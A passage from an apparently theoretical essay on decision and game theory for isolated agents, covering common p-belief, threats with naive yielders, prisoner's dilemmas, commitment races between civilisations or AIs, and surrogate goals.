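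The confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends a single message and Joanna's never replies. Lizzi is 99% sure it will arrive. If Joanna chooses B when she receives it, choosing B is worth 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01, or 1.94, to Lizzi. Joanna knows this, so she can safely choose B when the message arrives. The players therefore do better without confirmations, even though they know less about what the other has received.

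*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) gets a similar result by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can coordinate on B even though they have at most mutual knowledge of the conditions. Isolated agents with shared premises are more like these players than like Rubinstein's, because each gets its information from the same kind of source and neither waits for confirmation.

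### When near-certainty is enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, identified a kind of near-certainty that can replace common knowledge in such games. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on without end. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, credits them with a way to check the whole series at once. One looks for an event that meets two conditions whenever it happens:

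- everyone gives the event itself a probability of at least p, and
- everyone gives the fact in question a probability of at least p.

If such an event has happened, the fact is common p-belief.

In the version with a single message, the event is that conditions are special and the message has arrived. When this happens, Joanna is certain of it and Lizzi is 99% sure, so the special conditions are common 99%-belief. Choosing B is worthwhile for a player who is more than 2/3 sure that the other will too, so 99% is more than enough.

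With confirmations, no event meets the conditions at that level. The event that at least ten messages have arrived, for example, fails to meet them. If exactly ten have arrived, the player who sent the tenth has received no answer and thinks it slightly more likely than not that her message got lost, so she gives the event a probability just under one half. If a player lost only 1 instead of 4 by choosing B alone, she would need to be only 1/3 sure that the other would choose B, and the two could coordinate on B despite the confirmations.

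Each player has to be nearly sure of all the links in the chain together, not just of each one separately, because someone can be 90% sure of each of two things without being 90% sure that both are true. Morris constructs cases in which the first player is nearly sure of a fact, nearly sure that the second is nearly sure, and so on, and likewise for the second player, yet the fact is never even common 51%-belief. He also shows that more information can reduce common p-belief, as the confirmations do.

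The same test applies to doubts about premises. Suppose two isolated agents have the same premises, and each is 90% sure that the other has them too. The event that both have these premises meets the conditions, so whatever follows from them is common 90%-belief. The doubt does not grow from level to level, because it is the same doubt each time.

Doubt can still spread if some agents follow an argument further than others. Suppose each agent thinks the other is slightly more likely to have stopped one step earlier than to have got as far. An agent that reached the tenth step then has to consider that the other may have stopped at the ninth. An agent that stopped at the ninth would have the same worry about the eighth, and so on down to agents that never started. If those agents choose A, then with the payoffs in Rubinstein's game, everyone does.

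Agents that start from the same probabilities also can't disagree much if they are nearly sure of each other's conclusions. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two such agents' estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates are equal. Monderer and Samet showed that if the estimates are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman reduced this limit to 1 − p in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1993). If p is 95%, the estimates differ by at most 5 percentage points. But these results assume that the agents share starting probabilities, which isolated agents also can't confirm.

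### What guarantees a Nash equilibrium

Two players may need much less than common knowledge for their beliefs to be consistent. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what knowledge is enough to guarantee a Nash equilibrium, though players can also reach one by accident. They use "know" to mean "assign probability 1 to". In the simplest case, every player is rational and knows its own payoffs and what the others will do. Their actions then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the others. The players don't need to know that the others are rational or what the others know.

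A player often has only a conjecture, which gives a probability to each thing the others might do. Mutual knowledge is enough for two players' conjectures to form a Nash equilibrium. They do so if both players know the game, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. Suppose the second player thinks the first might choose a certain act. The second knows the first's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that the first is rational, so the act must be a best reply to what the first expects. The same is true with the players swapped.

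For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions also include a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs, and common knowledge of the conjectures. One reason for these additions is that two players might disagree about what a third will do, but even when everyone agrees, conditions like those for two players don't guarantee an equilibrium.

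In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails, and everyone thinks each is equally likely to choose either. Matt has a safe option worth 2 and a risky one worth 3 if their choices match and nothing if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, their choices are independent, so the risky option is worth 1.5 on average and Matt takes the safe one. But if Matt thinks their choices are correlated and will match 75% of the time, the risky option is worth 2.25 on average, and he takes it. All three players can be rational and know each other's conjectures, and still not be in equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger note that no number of further levels of knowledge guarantees an equilibrium unless the conjectures are common knowledge.

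Isolated agents are especially likely to be in Matt's position because they have reason to think distant agents' choices are correlated. A group of three or more therefore needs more shared knowledge than a pair does to be sure of reaching a Nash equilibrium.

Knowing another player's conjecture is a strong requirement, but Aumann and Brandenburger give an everyday example of how someone might meet it. A woman buying a car knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her, though he may not know that she knows. An isolated target might similarly know what a distant threatener would expect of targets in general.

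### A threat that everyone expects the target to refuse

In the earlier threat game, a threatened target loses 10 by yielding and 20 by refusing. The game has one equilibrium where the target yields and another where the threatener expects refusal and makes no threat. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions guarantee that the players' conjectures form an equilibrium, but don't determine which one.

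For the threat to be futile, the threatener only has to believe that the target is more than 3/4 likely to refuse. It doesn't matter whether the threatener thinks the target is rational, or whether the target has ever thought about the threatener.

The target has a reason to refuse only if it also believes that the threatener can tell refusers from yielders and will usually leave refusers alone. Suppose the threatener predicts the target's policy with 90% accuracy. It normally threatens only those it expects to yield, but with probability c it threatens everyone. The target then loses 2 + 18c on average by refusing and 9 + c by yielding, so refusing is better if c is below 7/17, or about 41%.

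| Level | Belief | When the threat's failure depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The threatener expects the target to refuse. | Always |
| **2** | The target expects the threatener to foresee refusal and respond to it. | When the target refuses only because it is a good policy |
| **3** | The threatener expects the target to have the belief at level 2. | When the threatener infers refusal only from the target's reasoning |

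The chain can stop at the first level if the threatener has other evidence that the target will refuse. The threatener might have the target's code, or know that targets of this kind hate giving in. The target's reasons for refusing then make no difference to the threatener. If the evidence is only about targets in general, a target that would secretly yield is as safe as the rest. Such a target has no reason of its own to refuse, unless it thinks its policy is linked to those of other targets or to the threatener's expectation.

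If the threatener has no such evidence, it has to reconstruct the target's reasoning, including the target's beliefs about the threatener. The target may have to do the same for the threatener, and then the chain has no natural end. The two can instead rely on common p-belief. Suppose each reasons from premises that lead targets to refuse and threateners to threaten only targets that would yield. If each is more than 75% sure that the other has these premises too, the threatener expects to lose by making the threat, and the target is better off refusing. Even if every threatener without the premises threatened everyone, the target would lose less than 5 on average by refusing and 10 by yielding.

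A threatener that has to make several separate inferences may be less than 75% sure that the target will refuse. Suppose each inference is 90% likely to be right, their errors are independent, and the target will yield if any of them is wrong. The threatener is then 81% sure of refusal with two inferences and makes no threat, but with three it is only about 73% sure, so the threat is worth making.

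## Naive participants

In most of the cases so far, both agents work out how the other reasons and adjust to it. A naive participant instead follows a fixed habit, such as giving in to every demand or always cooperating, and never considers how others model it. Its habit also changes what reasoning agents should do, because an isolated agent often can't tell whether a distant one is naive.

### Targets that always yield

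Even a naive target has to work out what a distant threatener wants, because the threatener cannot send it a demand. The target is naive because it then complies without considering whether its compliance is the reason for the threat. Someone who gave money out of fear of Roko's basilisk would be an example.

In the threat game, the threatener gains 9 when a target yields and loses 3 when it refuses, so the threatener gains on average if more than 1/4 of targets yield. A target loses 10 if it yields and 20 if it suffers the threatened harm. Suppose 30 of 100 targets always yield and the other 70 refuse.

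If the threatener can't tell yielders from refusers, it has to threaten everyone or no one. It threatens everyone, because doing so gains it 30 × 9 − 70 × 3 = 60. The yielders lose 300 in total and the refusers lose 1,400. If the threatener can tell them apart, it threatens only the 30 yielders and gains 270, and the refusers lose nothing.

In the middle row of this table, the threatener classifies each target correctly 60% of the time and threatens only those it classifies as yielders.

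| Accuracy in telling them apart | Yielders threatened | Refusers threatened | Threatener's gain | Yielders' total loss | Refusers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 60 | 300 | 1,400 |
| 60% | 18 | 28 | 78 | 180 | 560 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 270 | 300 | 0 |

A threatener can identify refusers with poor accuracy and still spare most of them. Of the 54 targets that look like refusers, only 12 would yield, too few to make threatening the group worthwhile. The threatener starts to leave this group alone once its accuracy passes about 56%. Both sides therefore benefit when the threatener can recognise refusers, but an isolated refuser can do nothing to make itself recognisable.

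According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortionists would pick the agents they judge most vulnerable, and extortion becomes less attractive as "never give in" attitudes become more common. The spread of these attitudes can protect naive targets too. If 80 of the 100 refused and 20 yielded, and the threatener couldn't tell them apart, it would lose 60 by threatening everyone, so it would threaten nobody. If it could tell them apart, it would gain 180 by threatening only the 20.

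Above the threshold, the refusers can't prevent threats by reasoning alike. If 30 targets yield by habit and the threatener can't tell who they are, it will threaten everyone even if the other 70 refuse. Those 70 then lose 20 each by refusing and 10 each by yielding, so even a policy-based theory recommends yielding. If they yield, the threatener's gain rises from 60 to 900. If the threatener can tell the two groups apart with the 60% accuracy in the table, the 70 lose an average of 8 each by refusing, so refusing is again the better policy.

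Naive yielders also reduce how often other targets can yield under Samin's compromise of yielding some of the time. When every target reasons, each can yield 24% of the time without making threats worthwhile. If 20 in 100 always yield, the other 80 can each yield only about 6% of the time. If 30 always yield, threats are worthwhile even if the other 70 never yield.

Retaliation could still make threatening unprofitable. With 30 yielders, the threatener's profit of 60 is less than 0.9 for each refuser it harms. It would lose by threatening if it expected each harmed refuser to take action in its own region that reduced the threatener's payoff by 0.9. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares such measures to a public good, because each agent would like the others to provide them. It expects the most vulnerable agents to contribute most, since they have most to gain. But naive yielders, who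 are the most vulnerable of all, wouldn't contribute anything.

A single naive target can be enough to make a threat worthwhile if the harm would fall on something that all 100 targets value. Suppose one device makes the demand of everyone and does the harm if anyone refuses. If one target yields and 99 refuse, the threatener gains 10 from the yielder but loses the usual 1 on the device and 2 on the harm, for a net gain of 7. All 100 targets lose 20, and the yielder loses another 10. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in is less attractive when others' refusal may trigger the harm anyway, but a target that yields by habit doesn't take this into account. But the 99 refusers could wipe out the threatener's gain if each made it lose only 0.08.

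### Threateners that ignore the response

A threatener can be naive too. It may build its device regardless of what it expects the target to do, because it evolved that way or because someone programmed it to. Refusal can't deter such a threatener, since deterrence works by changing the result of a calculation that it doesn't make. It loses 3 each time a target refuses, but it still threatens the next one.

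A target that knows it faces a habitual threatener should therefore yield, even if it follows a policy-based theory. (If the device would do the harm whether or not the target yields, the target should keep its resources.) In the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin makes the same exception for a boulder that rolled down naturally.

The target usually doesn't know which kind of threatener it faces. Suppose the calculating ones predict its policy perfectly and threaten only if they expect to gain. By the earlier calculation, always refusing is then better than always yielding if fewer than half of threateners are habitual.

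Yielding 24% of the time does better than always refusing, however many threateners are habitual. It still deters the calculating threateners, and it reduces the average loss against a habitual one from 20 to 17.6.

| Share of habitual threateners | Loss from always refusing | Loss from yielding 24% of the time | Loss from always yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 6.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
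| 50% | 10.0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 10.6 | 10 |

Always yielding becomes the best of these policies only when more than about 57% of threateners are habitual.

Yielding to habitual threateners and refusing the others would reduce the loss further, to 3 at a share of 30%, but it would give calculating threateners a reason to pass for habitual ones or to stop modelling targets altogether. One commenter on Samin's post suggested that calculating threateners could send someone with no authority to negotiate, as companies do when they leave complaints to customer service staff. Another replied that the agent to consider is whoever sent the messenger and benefits from the result.

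If calculating threateners can disguise themselves perfectly, the target should yield to apparently habitual ones no more than 24% of the time, which is the same policy as before. Telling the two apart helps only if the target has evidence that a calculating threatener couldn't fake. Samin proposed randomising the response in doubtful cases. For example, if some agents could turn into animals, one could sometimes tranquillise a charging animal instead of stepping aside.

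Habitual threateners of isolated targets may be rare. An isolated target that yields spends resources in its own region on the threatener's goals. This advances those goals, but the threatener receives nothing it could use to compete with its neighbours, and it has spent resources on the device. Competition should therefore tend to eliminate the habit, unless it is a by-product of an advantageous habit of threatening neighbours.

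If there are many habitual threateners, the right response also depends on whether the harms they threaten add up. Suppose the target loses 10 by yielding to one threatener, and three of them threaten to destroy the same thing, which is worth 20 to the target. It loses 30 by yielding to all three and 20 by refusing them all, so it should refuse, although it would have yielded to one alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a similar reason for doubting that several extortionists could profitably outbid each other with threats against the same target. But if each would destroy a different thing worth 20, the target loses 10 per threatener by yielding and 20 by refusing, so it should yield however many there are.

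### Partners that always cooperate or always defect

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent has a reason to cooperate only if enough possible partners will choose as it does. Let r be the share who will, and suppose first that the rest always cooperate. Cooperating then earns 3 with every partner. Defecting earns 1 with those who match and 5 with the rest, an average of 5 − 4r, so cooperating is better if r is above 1/2.

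Now suppose the rest always defect. Cooperating brings 3r on average and defecting always brings 1, so cooperating is better if r is above 1/3.

Naive cooperators therefore do more damage to the case for cooperating than naive defectors do. The agent gains 2 by cooperating with a partner who matches it. If it cooperates with a partner who always cooperates, it gives up 2, because it gets 3 instead of 5. Against one who always defects, it gives up only 1, because it gets 0 instead of 1. If k is the share who always cooperate and d the share who always defect, the agent should cooperate if

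2r > 2k + d.

The naive cooperators also suffer from the defection they cause. If 40% of agents match each other and 60% always cooperate, r is too low, so the matching agents defect. They average 3.4 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating, while the naive cooperators average 1.8 instead of 3. If the other 60% always defected, the matching agents would cooperate, although they would average only 1.2.

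The difference between the two kinds of naive partner disappears when each agent's choice loses it the same amount whatever the other does, as with the two civilisations that can each keep 100 units of resources or split them evenly between their goals. A civilisation that splits loses about 2.9 by its own standards, whether or not the other splits, and it gains about 7.1 if a matching partner splits. So it should split if r is above 41%, whichever habit the others have.

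In a comment on *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a LessWrong reader described an agent as choosing for a block of people who think the same way. Whether the block should cooperate depends on its size, the payoffs and what everyone else does. In Hofstadter's contest, cooperating made sense only if the block included at least seven of the 19 other players when the rest defected, or at least ten when the rest cooperated. The reader thought defecting had been right, because none of Hofstadter's friends had reasoned this way, but that cooperating might be right among experienced LessWrong users.

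In a postscript to his column, Hofstadter (1985) described a game in which naive defectors are the only danger. He named it Wolf's Dilemma after the mathematician Bob Wolf, who thought of it. Twenty people each sit alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter wrote that people push the button because they fear another player is dumber than they are, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they defect because they hope the other player is.

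Holding back has the higher expected payoff if there is more than a 10% chance that none of the other 19 will push. If everyone who reasons holds back, this condition is met as long as each of the others is less than about 11% likely to push by habit. People who hold back by habit don't weaken the case for holding back, because nobody can gain by exploiting them.

Naive participants may do better than people who reason. Hofstadter described a "reverberant doubt" that starts when a player suspects that one of the others might waver. This suspicion makes the player waver a little. Since the others are similar, they are probably wavering too. Each round of this reasoning makes pushing the button seem more likely, until everyone pushes. Hofstadter thought that a group of amiable slow thinkers might be more likely to get the $1,000 than a group of sharp logicians.

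Hofstadter also ran a lottery that showed what a few naive participants can do. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and each person could claim any number of entries by writing that number on a postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 readers would think about it seriously. Ideally, each would have rolled a 6,667-sided die and sent in a single entry only if one particular side came up, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000.

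He received more than 2,000 replies. A few readers told him that they had rolled a die and stayed out, but 33 people asked for a million entries each, and 14 asked for a googolplex, a number with too many zeros to print. Any one of these large requests would have cut the prize to less than a dollar. Another 1,133 people asked for one entry each, and many of them congratulated themselves on cooperating, but their entries alone would have cut the prize to less than $900. Their habit of taking only one was well meant, but the prize would have stayed large only if nearly everyone had taken none.

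### Doubt about how distant agents reason

With many isolated agents, naive participants may matter much less. Treutlein divides each type of agent, defined by its values and circumstances, into those who reason the way cooperation requires and everyone else. He assumes that the second group's choices are independent of the first's. An agent's decision to compromise is then evidence only about what the first group will do, so each type contributes less to the gains the less likely its members are to reason this way.

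In his earlier example with two equally common types, correlations of one percentage point made compromise worthwhile when there were more than 200 other agents. The same is true if only 1% of each type are reasoners, who all choose alike. If 10% are reasoners, compromise is worthwhile when there are more than 20 other agents.

In a large enough universe, the overall share of reasoners therefore doesn't matter. The agent makes its sacrifice once, in its own region, and naive agents elsewhere don't increase that sacrifice. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the agent risks wasting its one act of cooperation on a naive partner.

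The gains from compromise depend on whether reasoners are equally common among agents with different values. If 10% of an agent's own type are reasoners but only 4% of the other type are, compromise makes it worse off no matter how many agents there are. This is like the earlier case of an agent more closely correlated with its own type than with the other. Treutlein shows that such differences have the same effect as believing that the other type is rarer, so he doesn't model them separately. He admits that treating naive agents' choices as independent isn't entirely realistic. For example, an agent might think that others are more likely to be uncooperative if it cooperates.

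Where doubt about the other side does matter, it can reduce the gains from trade in two ways, by lowering the expected return on what each side gives and by leading each side to give less. Suppose each of two civilisations thinks there is a probability q that the other exists and reasons in the required way. If each gives y units to the other's goal, each one's expected value is √(100 − y) + q√y, which is highest when y is 100q²/(1 + q²).

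If q is 1, each civilisation gives 50 units and gains about 4.1 over being selfish. If q is 1/2, each gives 20 units and gains about 1.2. If q is 1/4, each gives about 6 units and gains 0.3. As q falls, each civilisation is less likely to receive anything, and would receive less if it did, because the other has the same doubt and gives less. Armstrong called this the "double decrease".

Treutlein finds the same effect in his model with many agents. The agents are of two equally common types, but each agent thinks others are more likely to share its own values. The table gives the gains from the Nash bargaining solution, calculated from his formulas, as a percentage of what an agent gets if everyone is selfish. The logarithmic column assumes each agent has a billion units of resources.

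| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability once it is small, whereas with logarithmic returns they fall roughly in proportion to it. Logarithmic returns diminish faster, so an agent loses little by giving up some of a large stock, and even a small gift is worth a lot to the other side. An agent that puts the probability at 10% gives 10% of its resources to the other type's goal under logarithmic returns, but only 1.2% under square-root returns. How far doubt weakens cooperation therefore depends heavily on how quickly the agents' returns diminish, which they would also have to estimate about each other.

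### Why habitual types help only in repeated games

Naive participants can also support cooperation among agents who can see each other's actions. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers two players facing a known number of rounds. If it is common knowledge that both are rational, they defect in every round. Both will defect in the last round, so neither gains later by cooperating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

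Suppose instead that the second player thinks there is a small chance that the first can only play tit for tat. If the first player is rational and defects when tit for tat would have cooperated, it reveals that it is not limited to tit for tat, and both defect from then on. By cooperating, it keeps the second player uncertain and earns more over the remaining rounds.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10% chance of a tit-for-tat player, Kreps and colleagues' formula implies that a rational first player will imitate tit for tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If the chance is 1%, it will do so as long as more than 602 remain. These limits are loose, so cooperation may last longer. Kreps and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is.

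Cooperation can continue even if the second player knows that the first is rational, as long as the first isn't sure that the second knows this. The first then keeps pretending to be a tit-for-tat player, and the second plays along because this benefits both. The same holds if the doubt is about a higher level of knowledge, so rational players can cooperate until near the end of the game unless it is common knowledge that neither is a tit-for-tat player.

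Andreoni and Miller tested this account experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. Guttman built an evolutionary model in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* to explain where the habitual players might come from. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation also becomes possible if the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge.

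Isolated agents can't build reputations, because a reputation requires past moves that the other player has seen and future rounds in which it will respond to them. Those future rounds make even a small chance of a habitual player important. Cooperating with a possible tit-for-tat player may bring a small loss now, but it could bring a gain in each of the next hundred rounds. If each agent chooses only once, only one round's gain can offset that loss.

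The habit also has the opposite effect when there is only one round. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating, so in a single round it is a naive cooperator. A rational agent facing one would get 5 by defecting and never be punished. The more such players there are, the weaker the case for cooperating.

In the repeated game, a rational player can pass for a habitual one because its opponent sees only its moves. Imitation also fails between isolated agents because they cannot observe each other's moves, and an agent that predicts another well enough to cooperate with it would also predict that it was only pretending.

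The closest substitute is a habitual agent that copies what it predicts its partner will do, as Oesterheld's simulating program does. An agent facing only such partners should cooperate. But if 10% of partners copy in this way and the rest always defect, cooperating has an average payoff of 0.3, while defecting has a payoff of 1.

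## Participants who are mistaken about each other

Unlike a naive participant, who doesn't reason about others at all, a mistaken one reasons about them from a false belief. Even careful reasoning from such a belief can lead both sides to an outcome that neither wanted. Agents in contact often discover such errors in time. A driver sees that the other car isn't slowing down, and a trader whose offer fails can make another. Isolated agents get no such feedback, so an agent that is wrong about the other can't learn of its mistake from anything that happens afterwards.

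### A game of chicken

Suppose two distant civilisations each want a bargain that favours their own goal. Each can either hold back or commit to demanding the larger share. To commit, a civilisation builds a machine in its own region that predicts whether the other has given way and, if not, ruins something the other values. The payoffs are invented, with the first civilisation's listed first.

| | Second holds back | Second commits |
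|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| **First commits** | 10, 2 | −20, −20 |

Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Committing is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Committing is therefore better if p is above 22/27, or about 81%.

If each civilisation thinks the other is 90% likely to hold back, each expects 7 from committing and 4.7 from holding back. Both therefore commit and lose 20, though neither has miscalculated. DiGiovanni distinguishes between the choice that is best given what an agent knows at the time and the choice that turns out best. Risking conflict can be worth it given what an agent knows, even though conflict always looks wasteful afterwards.

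The civilisations were wrong about each other's beliefs. If the first had known that the second also put the chance at 90%, it would have expected the second to commit and would have held back. Two conjectures of 90% do not form an equilibrium here, so by Aumann and Brandenburger's result for two rational players, the disaster can happen only if at least one side doesn't know what the other expects.

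Even if the civilisations could talk, they might not reach an agreement if their beliefs stayed the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that when both players of chicken expect to win, no agreement looks beneficial to both. Here each civilisation expects a payoff of 7, so it would reject mutual restraint, which is worth 5, and even a coin toss to decide who commits, which is worth 6.

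A correlation between the agents' choices makes restraint more attractive. Suppose one agent thinks the other is 90% likely to hold back if the first does too. The first agent should then hold back if it thinks the other is less than about 82% likely to hold back when the first commits. But it has to estimate the difference between these probabilities without ever having seen the other agent choose.

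### Races to commit first

Some agents have a reason to commit before making any careful estimate. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. In the chicken game, an agent that learns of the other's commitment does best to hold back and take 2, which leaves the other with 10. Each agent therefore wants to commit early enough that the other learns of the commitment before choosing.

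Kokotajlo explains that the race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An isolated agent learns about the other by reasoning. Once it has worked out that the other has committed, it is in the position of a driver in a game of chicken who has just seen the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window. The other agent had a reason to commit if it could predict that the first would work this out. Thinking for longer usually helps an agent, but here it can expose the agent to commitments it would otherwise never have known about.

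Suppose that an agent can commit now or keep thinking. If it commits while the other is still thinking, the other will work out that it has committed and hold back. If both keep thinking, both hold back. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to the other having already committed. Committing now is worth 10(1 − q) − 20q and continuing to think is worth 5(1 − q) + 2q, so committing is better if q is below 5/27, or about 19%. An agent therefore gains more from committing the more likely it thinks the other is to be still thinking. If both agents put q below 5/27, both commit and each loses 20.

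Commitments that were meant to be defensive can also lead agents into conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each alter themselves to punish bullying. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Many years later they meet and go to war.

Suppose two agents divide 100 units and get nothing if they disagree. The first can use at most 50 units, while the second can use all 100. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two-thirds of its maximum, which is 33.3 for the first and 66.7 for the second. If each agent insists on the solution that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7, and each regards the other as a bully even though both demands rest on a respectable principle.

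Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. He expects AIs to be more prone to them than people, because an AI could bind itself by changing its code and might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He remarks that it would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. He once resolved to reason updatelessly from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

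### Would sensible agents reward haste?

A natural reply is that agents would race to commit only if they gained by it, and sensible agents wouldn't let them gain. An agent that discovers another's hasty commitment doesn't have to give way every time. In the chicken game, if it gives way slightly less than 5/6 of the time, the other averages slightly less than 5 by committing, and would have done better with mutual restraint. This is Samin's rule for threats, applied to commitments. DiGiovanni calls the general version the "Fair Policy", under which an agent demands a fair share and rejects unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are.

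Kokotajlo also quotes Udell, who argues that a hasty agent could beat a careful one only by accident, because it would have to bind itself before understanding why doing so was useful. Kokotajlo discusses the related argument that any AI persuaded that it must commit before it is too late would also fall for many other silly arguments for acting at once, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

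The policy deters only agents that consider it before they commit, and a hasty agent may not. Against one that has already committed, an agent that follows the 5/6 rule loses about 1.7 on average, when it could have had 2 by always holding back. That loss may be worth accepting to discourage others, but it grows with the number of agents that rushed.

The reply also assumes that agents agree on what is fair and what is hasty. In the example with 100 units, each agent can follow the Fair Policy and still reject an offer that the other considers fair. Haste is also hard to define, because every agent has to stop thinking at some point, and one that considered a thousand cases before committing will look hasty to one that considered a million. Each can think that it is being careful and refusing to reward the other's rashness.

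The commenter Interstice suggested that an agent might keep its demands modest because it expects most others to accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni answered that an agent with a high demand can use the same reasoning, since it can expect others to notice its commitment and ask for less. Insisting on fairness with everyone is also risky if some agents are already committed to high demands.

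### Different expectations about the same game

Agents may fail to coordinate even if each can read the other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three slots. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and the last is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

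Suppose each person thinks the other will probably submit a flexible program, which demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always demands the other one. The best reply to a flexible program is a rigid one, which never gives way. Both people therefore submit rigid programs, and they never meet. Giving in would have guaranteed a person 1, while a rigid program gets 3 against a flexible one and 0 against another rigid one. Being rigid therefore looks better to anyone who thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to be flexible. The programs can read each other perfectly, but only after their owners have chosen them without knowing what the other would submit.

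DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, and probably a more realistic one for agents that can't learn from each other.

DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that capable agents would converge on the same beliefs. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, pay attention to different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Experience won't necessarily make their beliefs converge either, because how well a bargaining strategy works depends on the other party. A civilisation whose rivals at home usually backed down may learn to expect this from everyone. If the other civilisation learned the same lesson from its own rivals, each will put the chance that the other backs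 down at something like 90%.

The effect of such differences depends on what the agents do when they disagree. Treutlein shows that agents reach an efficient compromise only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. In the earlier example of two civilisations with 100 units each, both get about 14.1 if they weight the two goals equally. If each gives its own goal twice the weight of the other's, each spends 80 units on its own goal and 20 on the other's, and gets about 13.4, which is only a small loss. In the chicken game, the same kind of disagreement leads to −20, because each side punishes departures from the division it considers right.

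### Overrating similarity

An agent can also be too trusting. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the first agent thinks the second is 90% likely to match its choice. That is above the 5/7 threshold for cooperating, so it cooperates. The second sees no connection between them and defects, so the first gets 0 and the second gets 5. Because the agents are isolated, the first doesn't learn the result, which would have given it some evidence that it was wrong.

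Suppose that agents who believe in the link cooperate and those who doubt it defect.

| | Second believes in the link | Second doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| **First believes in the link** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First doubts it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents overrate their similarity, both cooperate and the error does no harm. If both doubt it, both defect, and so make the same choice despite their doubt. Believing in the link or doubting it has the same payoffs as cooperating or defecting in the original dilemma. An agent therefore can't escape the dilemma by deciding to believe, because it would do better as a doubter whatever the other believes. Armstrong's self-confirming linkings, which are true if the agents believe them, are therefore safe only for an agent with good reason to think the other believes them too.

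The more distant agents there are, the more an agent can lose by slightly misjudging them. Treutlein gives an example with two equally common types, in which each compromise by an agent's own type lowers its payoff by 1 and each compromise by the other type raises it by 2. Suppose there are 1,000 other agents, and an agent believes that 10% of each type reason as it does. It expects to gain 49 by compromising, but if only 4% of the other type reason this way, it will lose 11. Treutlein's model assumes that all agents start from the same probabilities, and he lists relaxing this assumption as important future work.

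### Surrogate goals

Since agents can't rule out such errors, several researchers have looked for ways to make them less harmful. One is to give an agent a surrogate goal, which makes it care about preventing something it would otherwise not mind, in the hope that threateners will threaten that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

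In the earlier threat game, the target loses 20 if the threatener's device does the harm. Suppose the target makes itself respond to a threat to paint a certain rock blue exactly as it responds to the original threat. A threatener that threatens to paint the rock is as likely to get what it wants as before. But if the target refuses, the rock is painted blue, which harms nothing the target originally valued. If the target yields, it still loses 10, so this surrogate goal limits the damage from failed threats without preventing threats.

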